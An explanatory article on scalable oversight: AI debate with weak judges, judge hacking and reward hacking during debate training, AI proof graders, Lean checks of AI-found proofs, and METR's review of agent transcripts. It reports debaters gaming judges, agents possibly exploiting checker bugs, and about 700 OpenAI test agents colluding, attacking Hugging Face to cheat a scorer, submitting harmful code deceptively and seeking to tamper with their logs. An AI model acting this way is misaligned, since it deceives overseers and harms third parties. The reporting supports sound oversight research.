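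Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 averages the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for incorrect ones. The invented evaluator in the first section, which flagged 80 of 100 faulty outputs and 90 of 900 sound ones, has an F1 of 0.59 for faulty outputs and 0.94 for sound ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.76. An evaluator that never flagged anything would have a macro-F1 of only 0.47, although its accuracy would be slightly higher.

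The table shows how many points debate added to this score, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own:

| Debaters → judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking: no critic → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
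| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% → 53% |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, because the judge's score without a critic rose. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge approved a smaller share of wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as it did without debate. Approving a wrong solution does more damage in training than rejecting a correct one, as with OpenAI's code graders.

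### Why some judges gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the three successful pairs but not in the other two. One was that the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much. All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that did not predict where debate would help.

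The judge also had to test the criticism instead of repeating it. If a critic names an input on which a program supposedly fails, a careful judge works through the program with that input. The judges in the last two rows often just summarised the critic's claims, and they checked less than when there was no critic.

Debate helped less when the judge was stronger. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that was debating, the judge's score without a critic rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while its score with debate rose only from 83.3 to 83.7. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

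Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94–99% of the time. A developer who needs only a verdict could therefore ask for one critique and skip the rest of the debate. On the two Qwen pairs, adding a second proposer that defended its own solution, instead of a critic, made no clear difference to the larger judge and made the smaller one worse.

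Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, describes the result as a minimum capability the judge must reach.

The experiment also does not test the main danger, a critic that lies, because nobody had trained these critics to win. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well.

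### Judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges the Claude Opus 4.5 debates about unfamiliar science that had helped people. Each judge chose between the true and the false statement before and after reading:

| Judge | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% |
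| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% |

Accuracy rose for GPT-5.2 and fell for Gemma, a small open model, and only these two changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy also fell for two other small open models.

Most of these facts were probably in the larger models' training data. These models started with far higher accuracy than the human judges, so they had little left to learn, but a lying debater could still talk them out of a correct answer. To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general view of the topic. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, and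 a model may follow one instruction more closely than the other.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. A judge close to their level gains little, and a very weak one cannot follow the argument. Human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they presumably knew the least about these topics and gained the most from debate.

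### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the gap in ability affects oversight. They treated oversight as a game that either the overseer or the system it oversees wins, and rated both sides with Elo scores, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

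With equal ratings, the chance of winning is 50%. Against an opponent rated 200 points higher, it is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%, and against one rated 400 points higher, it is 1/11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues compared them with each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general rating, and level off once the model plays as well as possible. The slope can differ between the two sides. When models hid malicious code in programs, more capable attackers won more often, while more capable inspectors did only slightly better. In debates over a set of commonly misunderstood questions, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge, which is what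 an overseer would want. On one of the other three question sets, however, neither side's skill changed much with general ability.

The researchers then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each succeed together only 73% of the time. They calculated the best possible chance of overseeing a model whose general rating is 400 points higher than the first overseer's:

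| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Although debate leads, its 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge that chose between the two sides at random would be right half the time. Smaller steps in capability cannot help much either, because in debate the first judge faces almost the same odds whether its opponents are slightly or much more capable. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American safety standard for nuclear reactors that allows less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

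The results also come from older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are several generations behind the best models of late 2026. The trends may not hold beyond the range the researchers measured. The debaters had no chance to learn from winning. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### What happens when debaters train to win

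Training gives debaters many chances to find a judge's weaknesses. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a benefit from such training, but its debaters defended assigned answers about a story that the judge could not read. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let a model choose its own answers to hard mathematics problems and hid only its private reasoning from the judge.

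In one experiment, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge did not change during training. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the larger model could at first, but the larger model soon overtook it.

1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
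3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest. Six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution and there was no critic. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers, as an estimate of the best achievable result. In the other runs they used the true answers only to measure accuracy:

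| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The reported statistics also overstate the certainty of this result, because they count several attempts at the same problem as independent.

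The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks. A method that stays accurate is therefore safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts continued to track the true answers for much longer.

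Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than in the baseline, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. One critique then protected the judge less well, but letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of the stronger judge with one critique. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding that later speeches add nothing, perhaps because the judges in that study were more capable or its debaters were not in training. The exchanges were not encouraging, since the critic invented quotations from the solution and the solver answered with accusations in bold and capital letters.

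### Hacking the judge

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses instead of being right. In debate, both the solver and the critic can do this. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour length. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Their word limit stopped the critic from dominating, but it also leaves a critic little room to explain a subtle error.

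In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics through debate without such a balance. Each training step used 512 debates, judged by the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose, ending between that of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers. But after about 50 steps of the longer version of the debate, the critic led the judge to reject more and more correct solutions.

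The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Sometimes it first called the solution correct and then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the same change happened more slowly and did less damage.

Accuracy could improve while the judge got worse because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so a correct solution only has to do better than the alternatives. If the judge approved 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, for instance, it would reject most correct solutions but still reward them at four times the rate of incorrect ones. Wells and colleagues argue that a poor judge may be acceptable if users only see the proposer's answers. However, such a judge would be useless for deciding whether to accept a particular answer, and the small remaining difference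 in approval rates could disappear with further training.

The researchers blame the hacking more on the rules of the debate than on the models. The critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, loses nothing by being dishonest, and speaks last. Possible fixes include a penalty when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, and simultaneous final statements from both sides. It is unclear whether these fixes would last or whether the critic would find another way to exploit the judge. The plotted results come from one random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the baseline. The gain in accuracy is therefore less certain than the hacking, which they saw with both judges.

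Kenton and colleagues' critic faced the same incentive. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. This is a problem for the approach that worked for Elasky and colleagues, which let critics agree without penalty. Kenton and colleagues also tried using the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned this slowly, although in a separate test the same model learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well. Persuading a weak judge honestly may be harder to learn than finding its blind spots.

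One way to avoid a hostile critic is not to train it, but the evidence conflicts on whether a fixed critic helps. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic did no better than training with none. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this made the chosen solutions more persuasive and less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the best critiques as well brought only small gains that could be due to chance.

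### Errors that a debater can search for

A longer debate gives a dishonest debater another way to hack the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a dishonest debater could win if the judge makes systematic errors, getting the same kinds of claim wrong every time. Debates that narrow a dispute to one simple claim are vulnerable because the debaters influence which claim the judge finally sees.

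Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of simple claims. If its errors are random, a liar who reaches the last step wins 1% of the time, and taking the majority of three separate verdicts reduces that to about 0.03%. If the judge always errs on the same claims, asking again does not help, and a liar who knows which claims those are can steer the debate towards one of them. If the liar can choose from 300 unrelated claims, there is about a 95% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one, so its average accuracy of 99% offers little protection.

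People make systematic errors too. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats these errors as a weak point of debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that tricks such as jargon and padding moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. But a model in training can try far more arguments on an AI judge than on people, and whatever it learns will work on every copy of that judge.

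Voudouris and colleagues propose juries of different judges, since a lying debater would then need a claim that most of them get wrong. Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges and found limited support for this idea. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven brought no clear improvement. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outvoted judge gave up a right answer during discussion 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed models from several companies, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given those judges different invented personalities, so the variety of models may not explain the gain. None of the debaters had trained against the panels.

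## Mathematical proofs: AI graders and machine checkers

In mathematics, developers can sometimes avoid judge hacking by using a mechanical checker, a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The result does not depend on how convincing the proof sounds. But the checker works only on proofs in a formal language, and mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language. To grade those automatically, developers have to train an AI evaluator.

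### Training a grader for written proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such an evaluator, which they call a verifier. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work when the problem already states the conclusion and asks for a proof of it. Models trained on final answers also often declared faulty proofs valid. DeepSeek's training went as follows:

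1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs for them.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs using a rubric. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw 0.
3. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.
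4. Mathematicians also rated some of the verifier's analyses. From these ratings a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The verifier then trained further, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.
5. A prover learned to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward.

The fourth step closes a loophole in step 3. If a proof deserves 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero, a verifier that missed this and invented a different fault would still earn the full reward for scoring the proof 0. Training with the meta-verifier raised the average rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, so part of the improvement could be reward hacking.

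The prover had a different weakness. When it had to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × (1 − |prover's own score − verifier's score|) × meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment

The table shows the result when the meta-verifier gives honest self-assessments a rating of 1:

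| Proof | Prover's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, with the real fault | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

Admitting a flaw earns more than hiding it, and repairing it before submitting the proof earns the most.

### Repeated checks in place of expert labels

As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find, so DeepSeek automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of those checks confirm it. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses are valid, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or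 send them to experts. This procedure replaced expert labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

The method works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Repetition also helps when a flaw is merely hard to spot. If one analysis has a 5% chance of noticing it, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But repetition does not correct the verifier's systematic errors. A faulty proof that passes because of such an error enters the training data with a perfect score, and the prover learns to write more proofs like it.

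For the hardest contest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It used the reported faults to write better versions, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians then graded the best proof for each problem:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
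| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and on the others the model typically identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the verifier works, because people gave the final grades, though it covers only 24 problems. DeepSeek's prover also scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of easier problems, but the verifier graded those. Only DeepSeek's prover had been trained to score well with that verifier, so the comparison may favour it.

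People wrote the rubric, scored the first proofs and analyses, checked the automated labels and graded the contest results. They could do this because contest proofs are short enough for an expert to judge. Research proofs can be hundreds of pages long, which makes an AI grader's approval much harder to confirm.

An AI grader's objections can still be useful, because people can look up the step in question. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the draft appeared online in November 2026, the colleague who had posted it added that several people had reported problems they had found with AI models.

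### What Lean checks

Lean is the best-known language for formal proofs among mathematicians. Leo de Moura introduced it at Microsoft in 2013. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A textbook might call n² + n "clearly" even, but a Lean user has to prove it, for example from n² + n = n(n + 1) and the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows. Users can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

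Writing formal proofs used to take far too long for most research. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Unlike DeepSeek's verifier, the kernel does not become less reliable as proofs get longer or harder. Longer proofs only take more computing power to check, but that can be an obstacle. When Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London tried to check the Fermat proof, he quickly ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

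### The right statement

Lean cannot tell whether the theorem it has checked is the one that people had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard illustrates this with a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Setting a, b and c to 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. People would discover this mistake when they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

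An expert can spot either mistake at a glance, but many statements depend on long chains of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. When Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false.

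Sometimes the Lean code proves less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. But Lean code does not guarantee a paper's main result, since for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

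The code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the written one. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. A successful check therefore supports the theorem, but the written argument could still contain a mistake.

### Checking the checker

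A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Lean users guard against this by running important proofs through several independently written checkers, hoping they do not share a bug (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and a number came to light in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a valid proof, which would be a mechanical form of judge hacking. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

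He responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with its own formal proof. If set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a false statement. This holds for every possible input, including one designed to fool it. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no such guarantee, because it learned from examples, as the verifier did, and the two may miss the same faults. People still have to check that the statement proved about con-leche is the right one. This is the same problem as before, but for a single short claim that many experts can examine.

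### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. There was no ordinary paper. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

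Nobody could have read the proof in a day, but the Riemann hypothesis is proved. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They used four questions that Buzzard had published the week before:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement |
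| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools found an exact match with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it |

The last check used an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

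Only the first question required mathematical judgement, and people had already done that work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to make it easier to prove. The statement is also short and uses standard definitions, unlike that of the classification of finite simple groups. If nobody had vetted the statement, the proof might have been just as long, but the certificate would have been worth much less.

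*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the kernel accepted every one. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. The check also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Rubinstein ran the check with the help of Claude Code, but the result does not depend on Claude's judgement, because the verdicts came from the checkers and Rubinstein published the scripts for others to repeat.

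On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Within a day, Rubinstein had confirmed that it proved the same theorems, and six kernels had accepted it. Sernau also posted a "readable" edition about four times as long as the compact one.

### What mathematicians know about the proof

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, with the Riemann proof last.

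*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three parts. The first shows that certain sums over prime numbers stay small across long ranges of arbitrarily large numbers. The second shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would make these sums too large, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out nontrivial zeros with a real part below 1/2. Mathematicians understand the second and third parts well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory.

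Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November does not yet prove the central inequality. It reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. Computers took about a day to settle whether the proof was correct, while an expert with AI assistance had only begun to explain why it works.

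### Whether a proof is enough

Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had warned about this gap. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies treat problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions, the solutions come without this work, and often without proper credit to earlier mathematicians. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since solving problems becomes a worse measure of progress once it is the target. The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week.

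Others think that a verified result is valuable even before anyone understands it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks building on machine proofs extends mathematicians' tools in the same way.

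The Riemann proof supports this argument, because many earlier results assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised hypothesis held. The test no longer depends on that assumption, and its users need to know only that the hypothesis is true. But anyone who wants to apply the proof's methods to another problem has to understand them.

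In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, objects to ranking these aims. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to do so, while others feel the reverse. Gowers considers both attitudes legitimate and agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, which formal proofs strengthen whether or not anyone reads them.

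In a second response in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts that understanding is the goal but blames mathematicians' own institutions. He notes that universities have long judged people by their lists of publications, so it is strange to blame machines for producing publications efficiently. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes changing these incentives by giving mathematicians academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", as they already receive for solving an open problem.

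### Asking authors to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test authors' understanding directly. Its organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. They worry about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

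For the 2027 meeting, each submission therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas, the difficulties and the relation to earlier work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may prepare the slides with AI, but a listed author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all authors to be human and to take responsibility for the submission, and it limits each author to five papers. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the organisers expect reviewers to use it to support their own judgement rather than replace it.

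The video tests the author and gives little evidence about whether the result is correct. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects it to show that at least one author understands the paper, and to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He also worries that it will count against non-native English speakers. Reviewers also cannot interrupt a recording to ask a question, so an author could rehearse an explanation without being able to go beyond it.

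The rule is also limited by the shortage of human attention that makes AI evaluators necessary. STOC's previous two meetings each received about 800 submissions, and the public list on its site for 2027 has 1,665. One video for each would come to at least 555 hours, though reviewers do not have to watch them.

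## AI agents reading records too long for people

AI agents can leave records that would take one person far longer to read than the roughly 14 weeks of full-time work needed to watch every author video for STOC 2027. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running separately in cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the tests' automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

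METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outsiders tried to find out what the agents had done. METR is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems. The three were Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching, another member of METR's staff, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Unlike auto-review, which judges an action before it takes effect, they could only establish what had already happened.

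The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free, and METR took no other payment.

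### How the investigators divided the work

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. To answer them, the investigators ran twelve searches through all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. One looked for agents that tried to deceive people, for example, and another for agents that considered warning someone. Each search worked like this:

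1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in stretches short enough for it to take in at once, and listed the entries that best showed the behaviour.
2. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
3. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others on the list. It went back to some of the transcripts for context and wrote a report with its conclusions and the best examples.
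4. The investigators read the report and checked some of the passages themselves.

The fourth step was the bottleneck. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which often were hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to use much of the final analysis.

Reading transcripts one at a time can also miss what several agents did together. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some violations become visible only when an auditor compares many records. The investigators also found that the agents' messages made little sense alone, so they built a database that matched messages with the agents that wrote and read them.

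### Checks that need little reading

The investigators could test some of the AI agents' work against known facts. On their second visit, they checked whether their roughly 285 transcripts covered most of the attack. They drew 100 random messages and had an agent look for the author of each. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the author for only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the activity, and provided a much fuller set.

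In a new sample of 100 messages, an agent found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. With 99 of the 100 matched in one of these ways, the true share could be as low as about 95% from sampling error alone. METR concludes that the transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, but only a little over 90% of the activity, because parts of many transcripts were missing.

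The transcripts also did not give the time of each action. An agent wrote a program that found moments when the time appeared in a command's output and estimated the times in between. To test it, the investigators hid known times and compared them with the program's estimates. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

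These checks are convincing because the right answers came from a source other than the AI analyst. Nobody had a list of every attempt to deceive someone, so the investigators had to rely on spot checks for questions like that. Some of the passages they read were random, but their agents had chosen most of them.

Checking the transcripts an agent has flagged measures its precision, but to estimate its recall, people would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If they read 100 of these and found nothing, up to about 3% of the rest could still contain the behaviour. At a million tokens per transcript, the sample would take about 5,000 hours to read. Planting known examples, as OpenAI did with bugs for CriticGPT, would take much less time, but planted examples may be easier to find than real ones.

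### The errors they caught

One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong.

Other errors were matters of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious.

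Results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. Their final search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, gave a figure of around 50%.

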